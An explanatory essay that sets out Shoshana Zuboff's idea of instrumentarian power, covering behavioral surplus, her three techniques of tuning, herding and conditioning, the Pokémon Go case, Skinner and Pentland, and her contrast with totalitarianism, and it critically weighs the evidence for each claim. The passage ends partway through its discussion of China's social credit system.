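# Shoshana Zuboff's concept of instrumentarian power and how it differs from totalitarianism

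## What is instrumentarian power, and how does it work?

Instrumentarian power, or instrumentarianism, is Shoshana Zuboff's term for the power that companies gain when they can use connected digital devices to record what people do, predict what they will do next and change it. Zuboff, an American social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, devotes the last of the three main parts of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) to this form of power. Her first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), dealt with computers and authority in workplaces such as paper mills, and the 2019 book extends the subject to daily life. She coined a new word because critics of Google and Facebook kept using the word "totalitarianism", a comparison that she thinks hides the nature of the power they face.

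### The business behind the power

Instrumentarian power grows out of a business model that Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies take human experience as free raw material and turn it into data. For example, someone who uses a search engine leaves behind queries, clicks, misspelled words and a location. The company uses some of this data to improve the search results. Zuboff calls the rest, which the service does not need, behavioral surplus. Software uses the surplus to predict what people will do, and the company sells these predictions to other businesses in what she calls behavioral futures markets.

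Online advertising was the first such market. As Zuboff explained in her earlier article *Big other* (2015), Google's leaders feared that charging fees would slow the growth in users, so they turned to advertisers for revenue. This made advertisers the customers and users the source of supply. By 2019 she saw the same trade in insurance, retail and finance.

A prediction is worth more when it is more likely to come true, and a seller can improve its predictions by gathering more data or more varied data. Zuboff argues that competition eventually pushes sellers to intervene and bring about the behavior they have predicted. Suppose a café pays an app one dollar for each customer it sends through the door. Just by observing people, the app's owner can identify those with a one-in-ten chance of stopping for coffee, and earns an average of ten cents from each. If a well-timed message raises the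 chance to two in ten, the owner's earnings double and its prediction that these people will come is right twice as often, even though it has learned nothing new about them.

Zuboff calls the savings and profits from this kind of intervention "economies of action". In her account, they are why a business built on knowing about behavior becomes one built on shaping it.

### A definition in two halves

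In Chapter 12, Zuboff defines instrumentarianism as the "instrumentation and instrumentalization of behavior" for modification, prediction, monetization and control. Instrumentation is the equipment, such as phones, cameras, thermostats, cars and servers, that senses what people do, interprets it and acts on them in response. Instrumentalization is a social relation in which those who run the equipment treat everyone else as a means to paying customers' ends.

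The first can exist without the second, as two examples from her opening chapter show. In 2000 a group of computer scientists and engineers at Georgia Tech planned the "Aware Home", a house full of sensors whose occupants would also wear computers. The house would have constantly monitored their movements and tracked their medical conditions. But the designers wanted the occupants to keep this information on their own wearable computers and decide who else could have it.

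The Nest thermostat, which belonged to Google by 2018, has motion sensors and learns a household's habits. It uploads this data to Google's servers, under terms that let the company share household information with third parties. Two University of London scholars, whom Zuboff cites, concluded that a buyer who used Nest's whole system of connected devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

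The two homes use similar equipment, but only the second instrumentalizes the people who live in it. Zuboff makes the same point about fitness trackers, cars and refrigerators, since one can imagine versions of each whose data and controls only the owner can access. Her criticism concerns who controls the devices and for what purpose, so the fact that smart devices are often useful does not by itself answer it.

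### Big Other

In Chapter 13, Zuboff names the equipment Big Other and describes it as a "sensate, computational, connected puppet", with surveillance capitalism as the puppet master. The name plays on Big Brother, the all-seeing dictator of George Orwell's *1984*. Zuboff replaces "Brother" with "Other" because the equipment, as she describes it, registers people only from the outside, as organisms that behave. She traces this point of view to the behaviorist psychology of B. F. Skinner.

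Zuboff uses the image of a puppet master to reject the excuse that technology simply develops this way by itself. If a lender's software stops a car from starting, somebody decided that it should. She is less consistent about who is responsible. In Chapter 12 she writes of "puppet masters" in the plural, apparently meaning the people who run these companies, while in Chapter 13 the puppet master is an economic system.

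Zuboff coined the term Big Other before she developed the concept of instrumentarian power, which it now helps explain. She introduced it in the 2015 article while arguing with Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian had praised the new contracts that computer monitoring makes possible, such as a car loan that lets the lender remotely disable the car when the borrower stops paying. Zuboff replied that this does away with contracts altogether, because a contract is a promise between people who cannot be sure of each other. If a machine enforces the outcome, they have nothing to promise and no reason to trust each other. She "christened" the architecture that would do this Big Other, and in the same passage described it as a "ubiquitous networked institutional regime" and "the sovereign power of a near future".

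In 2015, then, Zuboff used one term for the machinery, the institutions around it and the power they produce. She contrasted this with Big Brother, who stood for command from a single center, and with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one observer can watch everyone. People inside a panopticon behave as the observer wishes but can stop once they leave, whereas nobody leaves a network that runs through homes, streets and bodies. She left "a more complete theorization of this new power" for later work.

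Zuboff presents that theory in the book, where she divides up what she had called Big Other. That name now refers only to the machinery, the power is called instrumentarian power, and surveillance capitalism directs the machinery. She repeats, almost word for word, the article's claim that power once came with owning the means of production and now comes with owning the means of behavioral modification. The division makes the theory clearer, because one can ask separately whether the machinery exists, who directs it, and how strongly it influences people. Zuboff has plenty of evidence on the first two questions. The third is harder to answer and depends on what the machinery does to behavior in practice.

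### Tuning, herding and conditioning

Zuboff sets out the methods in Chapter 10. Scientists and engineers who build connected devices told her in interviews about a change they call "actuation," in which a device that senses behavior can also trigger a response to it. She draws three approaches from these interviews: "tuning" and "herding," which are her own labels, and "conditioning," a term from psychology.

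Tuning means placing cues at the time and place where they will have the most effect. Some of these cues work below the level of awareness. Others are what the behavioral economists Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges, which predictably change people's behavior by changing how a choice is presented. Their standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit salad in front of the pudding but leaves the pudding available. Thaler and Sunstein had in mind nudges that benefit the chooser, but Zuboff objects that commercial nudges benefit whoever arranged the choice. The chief data scientist of a national drugstore chain told her that his company designs automatic digital nudges toward the behavior it favors. Even if they move only 5 percent of people, he said, those people have done something they otherwise would not have done.

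Herding goes further than tuning, which changes the odds of a choice. It rearranges a person's immediate situation so that the alternatives disappear, or nearly disappear. The disabled car is the clearest case, because the driver cannot decide to drive it anyway. A software developer gave Zuboff other examples, including a refrigerator that locks because its owner should not be eating and a television that shuts off so that the viewer will get some sleep. He summed up the method as "we let the music make them dance", which gave the chapter its title.

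Conditioning uses rewards to shape behavior. Skinner found that if he rewarded an animal each time it happened to do something, it would do it more often. By controlling the schedule of rewards, he could build up precise routines, such as pecking a button twice for a pellet of grain. The digital version replaces the grain with points, praise or recognition. The chief data scientist of a Silicon Valley education company told Zuboff that his firm records what users do, sorts good behaviors from bad and develops "treatments" or "data pellets" that select the good ones. He added that the firm could test how profitable certain behaviors were "for us".

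To do this well, a company must know which cues or rewards change which behaviors, and it cannot learn that from past data alone. It may find that people who saw a message bought more, but not whether the message was the reason. Varian's answer, which Zuboff quotes, is to run experiments continuously. Google runs thousands of them, showing randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a page and comparing what they do. A company observes behavior, predicts it, intervenes, measures the result and uses that result to adjust the next intervention. Software can do most of this without anyone's attention.

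The evidence for the three techniques is good on what companies want but weaker on what they achieve. The interviewees are anonymous and have some reason to exaggerate, since they are describing their own products, often in terms of what "we can" do. The drugstore chain's 5 percent is a figure of speech, not the result of a trial. Researchers at the University of Texas and the University of Central Florida, whom Zuboff also cites, examined thirteen electronic activity monitors and found many of the behavior-change techniques that clinicians use, but this doesn't establish how well the techniques work in those products. For measured effects, Zuboff relies mainly on Facebook's experiments on its own users, where the effect on any one person was small.

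### Pokémon Go

Zuboff uses the phone game Pokémon Go to try to show the whole apparatus at work. Its maker, Niantic Labs, started inside Google in 2010 under John Hanke, who had been a vice president for Google Maps. It became a separate company in 2015, with $30 million from Google, Nintendo and the Pokémon Company. By then Niantic had several years' experience with an earlier game, Ingress, whose players roamed their cities to capture "portals". Hanke recalled that the team was surprised by how much the players' behavior changed. He also said that the player needs a reason to go to a place, and that the game is "nudging you to have those interactions".

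Pokémon Go players have to go to particular places to advance in the game. They walk around outdoors with the app open. The phone's GPS locates them, and the screen shows cartoon creatures as if they were standing in the street, the park or the shop. Catching the creatures earns game currency, and players rise through levels by gaining experience points. From level five, they can join teams and fight at fixed sites called gyms.

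Niantic released Pokémon Go in the United States, Australia and New Zealand on July 6, 2016, and within a week it was the most downloaded app in the United States. Zuboff cites press figures showing that by July 8 the average user was spending about 43.5 minutes a day on it.

Businesses noticed at once. Zuboff reports that a pizza bar in Queens spent about $10 on "Lure Modules", virtual items that attract Pokémon to a chosen spot, and Pokémon appeared on the bar stools and in the bathroom stalls. The bar's food and drink sales rose by 30 percent over the first weekend, and later reports put them at 70 percent above average. On July 13 Hanke told the *Financial Times* that Niantic had a source of income besides selling items to players. Companies would pay Niantic per visit to be locations on the game's map, much as advertisers pay Google per click. McDonald's in Japan, Starbucks and Sprint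 made deals. In August Niantic told a US senator, Al Franken, that sponsors receive reports about visits and about what players do in the game.

All of that rests on press reports, Hanke's statements and Niantic's own letter. The game fits two of the three techniques fairly well, with the lure as a cue and the points as a reward. Herding fits less well because Zuboff defines it as closing off alternatives, and a player could always walk past the pizza bar, yet she writes throughout of players being herded.

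Zuboff interprets the sponsored locations as Niantic's behavioral futures markets. But a sponsor that pays per visit is buying the visit rather than a forecast of it, so the arrangement looks more like a commission on foot traffic. She could answer that this strengthens her case, because a seller who earns nothing until people turn up has a strong reason to make them turn up. That seems right, but her argument then depends little on the idea of prediction.

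Zuboff also holds that the steering took place "just beyond the rim of individual awareness". Players surely knew when they were standing in a Starbucks, which was selling a Pokémon Go Frappuccino at the time, but they could easily have missed that somebody might be paying for their arrival. Niantic did little to help them notice. Before the launch it had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the game would carry no ads, and its seven-page letter to Franken mentioned sponsored locations once and never mentioned the charge per visit, though Hanke had described that charge to a major newspaper a week after the release.

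Zuboff's largest claim, that the game brought sponsors close to "guaranteed outcomes", rests on thin evidence. The pizza bar is one business in the first days of a craze, and its owner bought a cheap item in the game and did not pay by the visit. Her "logical inference" that real-world revenues will grow with the company's ability to match people with locations is a forecast about the business, not evidence of what Niantic did. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, did complain to regulators that the company had set no limit on how long it would keep location data, but a company can keep such data without using it to steer people. Zuboff gives no figure for how many visitors to a sponsored shop bought anything, or how many would have gone there anyway. She also reports that enthusiasm for the game gradually faded, so players were able to stop playing despite any hold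 it had on them.

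## How does Zuboff get from B. F. Skinner to a "hive" society?

Zuboff sees products like Pokémon Go as a commercial version of what B. F. Skinner (1904–1990) wanted for society as a whole. Skinner was an experimental psychologist who spent most of his career at Harvard, where Zuboff, as a graduate student, used to argue with him. In Chapters 12 to 16 she connects his theory of behavior to his 1948 utopian novel, then to a data scientist working at MIT today, and finally to young people on social media. She ends with what she calls the hive, a society coordinated by machines and social pressure instead of politics and individual judgment.

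### Operant conditioning

In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, dogs learned to associate a signal with food, and the signal then made them salivate by reflex. Skinner's conditioning instead uses rewards to influence actions that an animal takes without such a trigger, which he called operants. If a man checks his phone, finds a message from a friend, and then checks more often, the message has reinforced the checking. This process is called operant conditioning.

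Messages arrive unpredictably, so any check might turn up a new one. Skinner called this a variable-interval (VI) schedule, because the wait before the next reward varies around an average. Animals on such a schedule respond steadily and continue for a long time after the rewards stop. Zuboff remembers a sign outside Skinner's laboratory that read "God is a VI".

Radical behaviorism, the philosophy Skinner built around his experiments, explains all behavior by a person's circumstances and past. It leaves no room for an inner self that starts actions by its own free will. If someone said that a man checks his phone because he is lonely, Skinner would answer that the loneliness needs explaining in the same way.

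### Freedom as ignorance

Zuboff traces this view to the physicist Max Planck, who held that fixed laws govern the world, including human behavior, and that people can discover them through mathematics. Max Meyer, who by her account wrote his dissertation under Planck, carried the idea into psychology. In a 1921 textbook, *Psychology of the Other-One*, he proposed that psychologists study a human being only from outside, as one organism among others, and leave out the soul, which he called "your own business".

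Meyer thought that a person's conduct is free only in the sense that the weather is free, because nobody knows all the causes. On this view, freedom shrinks as knowledge grows. Skinner applied this idea to praise and blame in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). People give more credit to an anonymous donor than to one who gives in front of cameras, because they can see what the donor on camera gets out of it. Skinner would say that if they knew enough about the anonymous donor's upbringing, they would stop giving that donor credit too.

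Meyer had humane reasons for wanting this change. Writing just after the First World War, he blamed the Inquisition and political terror on the habit of treating people as souls to be saved or broken. He also expected people who saw each other as organisms to find class divisions absurd.

The fact that an action can be predicted is weaker evidence that it is unfree than Meyer and Skinner supposed. An honest woman can choose to return a lost wallet even if a friend was nearly certain she would. Zuboff could have made this objection, but she mostly accepts their view that knowledge and freedom are opposed, and she sides with freedom.

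Zuboff traces Skinner's outlook to Meyer, but this is also doubtful. Skinner did praise Meyer, but in retrospect, in a 1974 book. *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner* quotes Skinner's autobiography, which names Watson's *Behaviorism* as "the book which brought me into psychology". Meyer stated the outlook early and clearly, but this does not make him its source.

### Walden Two

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner called for a "technology of behavior" as powerful and precise as physical technology to help with problems such as overpopulation and pollution. He had seen commercial uses for his science long before. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, though Zuboff gives 1951), he noted that a gambling machine could be "improved", from its owner's point of view, if it paid off only when the customer was playing very fast.

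Skinner had already imagined a whole community run on these lines in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). The community's founder, Frazier, calls it a "superorganism" that can work as smoothly as a champion football team. Without using force, the community arranges its members' surroundings from childhood so that they come to want what is good for the group, and it trains them out of anger and other emotions it considers wasteful. A small board of Planners governs without elections, since Frazier regards democracy as another kind of despotism.

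Skinner meant all this as a remedy for the violence of his time, and Zuboff reads the book as the opposite of Orwell's *1984*. Frazier admits that he cannot predict everyone's behavior, because there are too many factors to measure and the mathematics is too hard. Zuboff argues that Big Other's sensors and computers now supply the missing measurements and computing power, but that companies use them to make money.

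### Machines as a model for people

In Chapter 14, Zuboff asks what kind of society these companies have in mind. Her main evidence is a 2017 speech to software developers by Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Nadella described a factory where sensors send data to a central system, which learns the signs of a coming fault and shuts down the machine in about two seconds, or a tenth of a second if the software runs inside the machine. He also described a construction site where the system recognizes both people and tools. If a worker without the right credentials approaches a jackhammer, the tool sounds an alarm and disables itself, and people nearby come to deal with the problem.

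Zuboff treats the construction site as a blueprint for a society where rules are applied as settings and nobody argues about them. She finds the same idea in an article by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Sebastian Thrun, who helped develop its self-driving cars. They pointed out that when one self-driving car makes a mistake, all the others learn from it, while human drivers keep repeating each other's mistakes. Zuboff concludes that they want people to become more like machines.

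That is more than they wrote. In the passage she quotes, Schmidt and Thrun hope that AI tools will help people learn from the experience of others, as books and schools already do. The rule against untrained workers using jackhammers is also an ordinary safety rule, and automating it does not commit anyone to running a town the same way. Zuboff has stronger evidence in a Microsoft patent application, republished in 2016, for software that would monitor a person's calls, posts and searches for signs of a disturbed mental state. The inventors suggested that it could alert family and doctors, but also insurers and the police. But a patent application shows only what a company has thought of doing.

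### Pentland's social physics

Zuboff finds a fuller theory in the work of Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT who has advised Google and helped found many companies. She calls him this century's Skinner, though she notes that he never mentions Skinner.

Pentland's research began with measurement, the problem that had held Frazier back. He and his student Nathan Eagle gave 100 students and staff at MIT phones with special software and checked the phone data against surveys. They could predict where someone would be and what they would be doing within the next hour with up to 90 percent accuracy. Much of that accuracy probably comes from routine, since people at a university keep fairly regular hours. The figure also measures only prediction, and being able to predict people's behavior does not give anyone the power to change it.

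Pentland proposes to change people's behavior through their peers. In *Social Physics* (2014) he argues that ideas spread through a group as its members copy each other, and that data from phones and badges can be used to measure how well they spread. Someone who wants to change the group can "tune the network" by changing who talks to whom, or by rewarding people for influencing their friends. At a Bank of America call center, he persuaded the manager to let employees take coffee breaks at the same time, and he reports that the extra contact raised productivity by $15 million a year.

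From the book and his articles, Zuboff draws five principles of an instrumentarian society and matches each with something in Skinner.

| Zuboff's principle | In Skinner | In Pentland |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior for the greater good | A culture must deliberately shape behavior if the species is to develop | Data about everyone's behavior would help to prevent epidemics, crashes and waste |
| Plans replace politics | Planners govern without elections | A mathematical science of society guides officials and managers |
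| Social pressure for harmony | Reinforcement removes emotions that threaten cooperation | Incentives work through friends and peers |
| Applied utopistics, or putting a utopia into practice | The designer plans a total social environment | Researchers try out the theory in companies and cities |
| The death of individuality | "Autonomous man" is a myth that blocks progress | People's reasoning comes largely from those around them |

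The match is close on individuality but much looser on politics. In his article "The Death of Individuality", Pentland described the individual as a "fiction" when it comes to rationality. On politics, he wrote that a predictive science of society could change how officials, managers and citizens think, which falls well short of abolishing elections.

One of Zuboff's own examples also counts against the image of a hive in which everyone moves in unison. Pentland's team wanted to improve decisions on eToro, a trading platform whose users can copy each other. It used small incentives to connect isolated traders with others, but it also got traders who were too closely connected to interact less, which for them meant less imitation.

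Pentland argues that collecting all this data could help governments detect and stop infectious diseases sooner, waste less energy and water, and predict financial crashes. He sees the main obstacles as privacy concerns and the lack of agreement on how to weigh personal against social values, and he warns against ignoring the good that such systems could do. He also proposes a "New Deal on Data" that would give people the right to possess the data about themselves, control its use and have it destroyed.

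Zuboff's best question for Pentland is who "we" are when he writes that we can tune a city to perform better. Ownership rights over data don't answer it, because even if every resident freely handed over their data, somebody would still have to decide whether the buses should serve commuters or the poorest districts. That decision can't be made from a model of how people move around. Pentland may well be right about the benefits, but choosing among them requires politics.

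### A day without media

In Chapter 16, Zuboff turns to young people, who she thinks already live in something like a hive. She opens with a 2010 study led by University of Maryland researchers, who asked about 1,000 students in ten countries on five continents to go without media for 24 hours and then write about the experience. A clear majority in every country failed to last the day. Many wrote of boredom, loneliness, confusion or panic, and some compared themselves to addicts.

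Zuboff attributes their distress to their stage of life. Adolescents work out who they are partly by seeing how others respond to them, and in time they should develop a sense of self that does not depend on the group. Social media give them an endless supply of responses, with numbers attached, and the companies profit when they keep coming back. She argues that this makes it harder for them to become independent of the group, and she compares the pull of the feed to that of a slot machine.

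The study supports only part of this. The students had to give up phones, music and television along with social networks, so some may simply have missed being able to call home. The study also had no comparison group and relied on the students' own accounts. The results do show how thoroughly media had become part of student life by 2010, but a single day without media could not have shown whether the students had become worse at forming their own judgments.

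### Is Zuboff fair to Skinner?

Zuboff misreads Skinner on inner experience. She writes that his behaviorism was radical because it dealt only with observable action. But earlier behaviorists had already excluded thoughts and feelings because nobody else can observe them, and Skinner differed by letting them back in. He treated a toothache as a real event with only one observer. Zuboff even quotes him on events "at the private level" that are "important to the organism". He denied only that such events are the original causes of what people do. He is therefore a poor precursor of what she calls radical indifference, which means observing people's behavior without caring what it means to them.

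She also leaves out most of what he wrote about resisting control. *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* quotes his view that people act on the world and "are changed in turn by the consequences of their action". This applies to controllers too. Skinner used the term countercontrol for responses such as workers striking, pupils playing truant and voters throwing governments out. He thought control was most likely to go wrong when the controllers escaped its effects, so he wanted them to belong to the group they controlled. By that standard, he would have had good reason to object to a company whose users cannot see what it does to them.

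Still, Zuboff's alarm has some basis. The same paper notes that Skinner sometimes spoke of "total control" of operant behavior, and members of Walden Two cannot vote the Planners out.

Zuboff also makes some smaller errors, all of which make Skinner look more discredited or defeated than he was. She writes that a 1974 report for a US Senate subcommittee singled out Skinnerian methods for critical examination, but the report called positive reinforcement "perhaps the most benign" of the methods then in use. She also dates one of his last essays to 1990, "barely three years before his death", and finds weariness and despair in it. Skinner died in August 1990, so he wrote it in the last months of his life.

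### Do the companies follow Skinner?

In *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists?* (Culture Digitally, 2020), Shreeharsh Kelkar, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that they are not. He calls the engineers "behavioralists", whose ideas come from behavioral economics. That field grew out of the mid-twentieth-century revolt against behaviorism, when psychologists began to study the mind as a processor of information. These engineers think that people reason imperfectly and need well-arranged choices to help them do what they already want. Kelkar found this attitude among designers of online courses, and other anthropologists have found it among people who build music recommendation systems and electricity grids.

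Kelkar acknowledges the evidence on the other side. Nir Eyal, whose book *Hooked* teaches designers how to build habit-forming products, takes the idea of variable rewards from Skinner. The casino designers studied by the anthropologist Natasha Schüll wanted only to keep gamblers at the machine. One can add the data scientist who told Zuboff about his company's "data pellets", a phrase taken from the pigeon laboratory.

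Some designers borrow from Skinner directly, while many others arrived at similar methods by another route. Zuboff's criticism of the systems they build does not depend on this history, because engineers who sincerely see themselves as helpers can still build a system that offers something, records the response and adjusts the next offer. But the similarity in methods does not show that the companies share Skinner's plans for society. He had a definite idea of how people should live, whereas an advertising company will promote both running shoes and fried chicken.

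### Can behaviorism become true?

A critic writing in 2024 objected, more fundamentally, that Zuboff's belief that people are self-determining agents is incompatible with her belief that companies can steer them by behaviorist methods. If people are self-determining, behaviorism is false and its methods should fail, so the main victims are the advertisers who pay for them. If the methods work as well as she fears, the free self she wants to protect never existed. The critic adds that behavior, as the platforms understand it, exists only as a statistic. A company might raise the share of people who buy a product from 2% to 5%, but this has no meaning for any one of them.

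The statistical point proves too little, because if three more people in every hundred buy something because of what a company did, the company changed what those three did, even if nobody can identify them. Doctors accept the same kind of evidence that smoking kills people.

Zuboff's best reply to the main objection comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom she quotes in Chapter 13. Arendt wrote that the trouble with theories of behaviorism is "not that they are wrong but that they could become ...". On this view, self-determination is an ability that people develop through practice and can lose, much as they can lose a language they no longer speak. So it is consistent to believe that people are able to govern themselves and that a society could train them out of it. The critic allows that there may be a sensible position between full autonomy and mechanical response, and Arendt's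 remark gives Zuboff a way to hold one.

If autonomy can wear away, as this reply holds, Zuboff needs evidence that people are losing it and that the platforms are the cause. Arendt does not help her with the second point. Writing in the 1950s, Arendt described a society of jobholders who had let their work and its routines carry them along, and she thought that behaviorism already described them rather well.

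## How does instrumentarian power differ from totalitarianism?

In Chapter 12, Zuboff draws on Arendt's work on totalitarianism, and on other mid-century scholars, to argue that Google and Facebook are not totalitarian, although their critics often call them that. Under totalitarianism, Hitler and Stalin used terror and ideology to try to possess the whole person and the whole of society.

Zuboff thinks that mistaking instrumentarian power for totalitarianism does practical harm. People once called cars "horseless carriages" because they understood a new machine through a familiar one. Similarly, someone who expects Big Brother will watch for secret police, censors and prison camps. If none appear, that person may decide there is little to fear and overlook a company that changes people's behavior by gentler means.

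According to Zuboff, early critics also described totalitarianism in terms of an older model, imperialism. Other observers missed the danger. In August 1939 *Look* magazine published an article on the Soviet Union by Walter Duranty, a former Moscow bureau chief of the *New York Times*. Stalin's police had executed hundreds of thousands of people in 1937 and 1938, but Duranty described the purge as "one of the periodic cleansings of the Communist Party". A caption praised Stalin for listening to his associates before he made decisions.

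This history supports Zuboff less than she suggests. She acknowledges that Duranty's socialist sympathies misled him, so the newness of Stalin's rule was not the only obstacle to understanding it. She also traces the word "totalitarianism" to the fascist philosopher Giovanni Gentile, but the liberal journalist Giovanni Amendola had used "totalitarian" against Mussolini in 1923, before the Fascists proudly adopted it. And Arendt devoted one of the three parts of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) to imperialism because she thought colonial rule had helped prepare the way for totalitarianism. An older form of power can help explain a new one, as long as people also look for where the comparison fails.

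### Possession of the soul

Gentile held that the state is a single living whole to which individuals should surrender their separate lives. *The Doctrine of Fascism* (1932), which he wrote with Mussolini, describes fascism as "a discipline of the whole person". That same year, Stalin told writers gathered at Maxim Gorky's house in Moscow that producing souls mattered more than producing tanks, and toasted the writers as "the engineers of the soul".

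Zuboff sees this claim on the soul as the defining feature of totalitarianism. These leaders wanted more than outward obedience, which left room for private doubt. Arendt argued that they tried to remove this doubt by isolating people, since only a completely isolated person will give total loyalty. Someone without family, friends or comrades can get a sense of having a place in the world only from the movement. Terror produces this isolation, because trusting anybody becomes dangerous when the police arrest innocent people and any neighbor may be an informer. Arendt compared terror to an "iron band" that presses people together until they have no room left to act freely.

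Totalitarian power takes an enormous amount of work. Zuboff writes that it "cannot succeed by remote control" because it needs jailers, torturers and informers who deal with their victims in person.

Zuboff describes what totalitarian leaders wanted, but their successors often demanded less. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window without thinking about it. The authorities don't need him to believe it, as long as he behaves as if he did. Havel called this system "post-totalitarian", so his example does not refute Zuboff's account of Hitler and Stalin, but it means that a one-party state can also aim only to control behavior.

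### The two powers side by side

Zuboff's comparison runs through Chapters 12 to 14.

| | Totalitarianism | Instrumentarian power |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Violence and terror | Behavioral modification |
| Target | The soul | Behavior that machines can measure |
| Origin | A political project, centered on the state or a movement | A market project |
| Aim | Total possession of people | Total certainty about what they will do |
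| Belief | Everyone must accept the ideology inwardly | What people believe does not matter in itself |
| Conformity | Necessary, but not enough without inner conversion | Irrelevant, if behavior can be recorded and shaped |
| Personal ties | Terror destroys them | They are welcome, because they produce data |

The contrast over belief is less clear than it looks in the table. Zuboff writes that instrumentarian power has no ideology, yet in Chapter 13 she attacks an "inevitabilist ideology" that presents the companies' methods as a force of nature. One can reconcile the two statements. The companies benefit if the public and lawmakers accept this story, but they do not check whether each user believes it, whereas Stalin's police looked for disbelief and punished it.

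Conformity is a bigger problem for Zuboff. In Chapter 13, she says that the companies do not need people to submit to social norms or conform to the group to win acceptance. But social pressure holds together the hive she describes in the following chapters. She could answer that companies use this pressure only where it makes behavior more predictable, but then conformity sometimes matters to them.

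Zuboff also thinks the two powers have much in common. Both took people by surprise. The Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich wrote in 1954 that virtually no one before 1914 had foreseen what was coming, and Zuboff expects later generations to say something similar about the present. Both powers also aim at totality. Her evidence about the companies includes Google co-founder Larry Page's description of its search engine as "trying to understand everything in the world". That is a total ambition, but it is an ambition to know things, and Page was explaining how to answer people's questions.

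Finally, both powers exploit social breakdown. Arendt wrote that totalitarianism became the century's curse "only because it so terrifyingly took care of its problems", and Zuboff imagines a future thinker writing the same about instrumentarianism. The problem she has in mind is the loss of trust. In US surveys, the share of people who think most others can be trusted fell from nearly 50 percent in 1985 to 34 percent in 1995 and 30 percent in 2014. Most of that fall came before Google existed, so the figures fit her claim that the companies took advantage of distrust, but they give little reason to think the companies caused it.

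### Radical indifference

Radical indifference, Zuboff's term for not caring what people's behavior means to them, requires neither malice nor goodwill. Suppose a woman searches late at night for the symptoms of her mother's illness. A friend beside her would see that she is frightened. An advertising system records her search terms, the time and the pages she stays on, and may show her an advertisement for a care home.

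Zuboff says that this way of observing produces "equivalence without equality". Everyone is treated alike as a source of data, but this does not give them equal rights or respect. She rejects the saying that users of a free service are the product. She argues that the product is the prediction made from their data, and she compares the user to an elephant that poachers leave behind after taking its ivory.

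Zuboff's example in Chapter 18 is a 2016 memo by the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth, which leaked in 2018. Bosworth wrote that somebody might die in a terrorist attack coordinated on the company's tools, "and still we connect people". He later said that he wrote the memo to provoke debate and didn't agree with it even then. It is still a clear example of Zuboff's idea, because Bosworth described more connection as a success whatever people used it for.

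Companies that are indifferent in this sense still try hard to detect moods and personality traits, because a lonely or anxious person may respond to different messages. They have no commercial reason to care that the person is lonely. A totalitarian official cares a great deal about what people feel, which is why Zuboff thinks the two attitudes are opposites.

### *1984* and *Walden Two*

Zuboff illustrates the contrast with two novels. In Orwell's *1984* (1949), the Party arrests Winston Smith, who secretly hates it. His interrogator, O'Brien, explains that the Party is "not content with negative obedience" and converts its enemies before it kills them. After torture, Winston sincerely loves Big Brother. In Skinner's *Walden Two* (1948), Frazier says "We don't use force!" and relies on behavioral engineering instead.

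Critics often confused the society in *Walden Two* with a totalitarian one. The historian Lewis Mumford called it a "totalitarian utopia", and in 1971 *Time* magazine compared it to Orwell's world. Zuboff considers this confusion dangerous.

Unlike totalitarianism, instrumentarian power does not require people to hold particular beliefs. Orwell's Thought Police would hunt down a man who follows every rule but thinks the rules are foolish, because the thought itself is a crime. An advertising company would not object to him as long as he kept using his phone and buying things.

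Walden Two falls between these cases. Frazier complains that "a system of beliefs implanted within their skins" keeps people in their places, and his community trains its members' emotions from childhood. Skinner's planners therefore care more about people's inner lives than an advertiser does, which makes the novel an imperfect model of radical indifference.

Orwell's *1984* does not fit Zuboff's comparison perfectly either. The Party demands devotion from its own members, but about 85 percent of the population are "proles", whom it mostly leaves alone and supplies with a lottery, lowbrow films and machine-composed songs. One of its slogans is "Proles and animals are free". The Party does not care what most of them think, because it believes their thoughts make no difference. Zuboff does not discuss the proles in her comparison, although their situation is the closest in the novel to life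 under instrumentarian power as she describes it.

In a later article on Orwell for *Time*, Zuboff wrote that Big Other's knowledge "is about us, but it is not used for us". The same is true of the Thought Police's files. Both powers involve one-sided knowledge, but they differ in how the people who have it use it.

### Governments that want the data

Zuboff attributes instrumentarian power to the market, but she recognizes that states want it too. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, officials in several countries pressed Google, Facebook and Twitter to remove terrorist content. A government agency could get a post removed without a court order by reporting it as a breach of the company's terms of service. In a January 2016 memo, the White House encouraged the companies to develop a "radicalism algorithm", something like a credit score for extreme content.

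Chapter 13 has other examples involving the police. The company Geofeedia used social media to track protesters and union organizers and gave them "threat scores". In New Orleans, police secretly worked with the data company Palantir to predict who would commit violence or become its victim. In 2017, police used data from a man's pacemaker to charge him with arson.

These examples show that governments depend on private companies for data, which is Zuboff's main point. They are weaker evidence that governments use instrumentarian power. The pacemaker data helped the police build a case, but they then relied on arrest, trial and the threat of prison, without tuning or conditioning the suspect. Much of the demand Zuboff describes is for better information, which a state can use to direct ordinary coercion.

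In *Capitalismo de vigilancia*, a review of Zuboff's book, Lucas suggests that vast collections of data, whether held by companies or states, seem less alarming when we tacitly identify with the people in charge. He notes that Barack Obama's campaigns were the first to use data to target voters on a large scale. But political sympathy is a poor safeguard, since the data remains when a different government takes over.

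### China's social credit system

Zuboff's most ambitious example of state use is China's social credit system, which she calls the "apotheosis" of instrumentarian power used by an authoritarian state. She describes a plan to score every citizen's conduct from public and private data, then reward or punish people automatically. But she adds that the project was still spread across many separate trials and that experts doubted a single system could work.

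Later research has greatly strengthened those doubts. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar whom Zuboff quotes, described the system in a 2018 paper as a collection of initiatives with a similar logic rather than one integrated whole. In *Social Credit* (2023), Vincent Brussee found that it had no national score for individuals, used fairly little advanced technology and dealt largely with whether businesses obeyed regulations. Some cities did give residents points, but in Rongcheng, the best-known case, officials recorded many of the good and bad deeds by hand.

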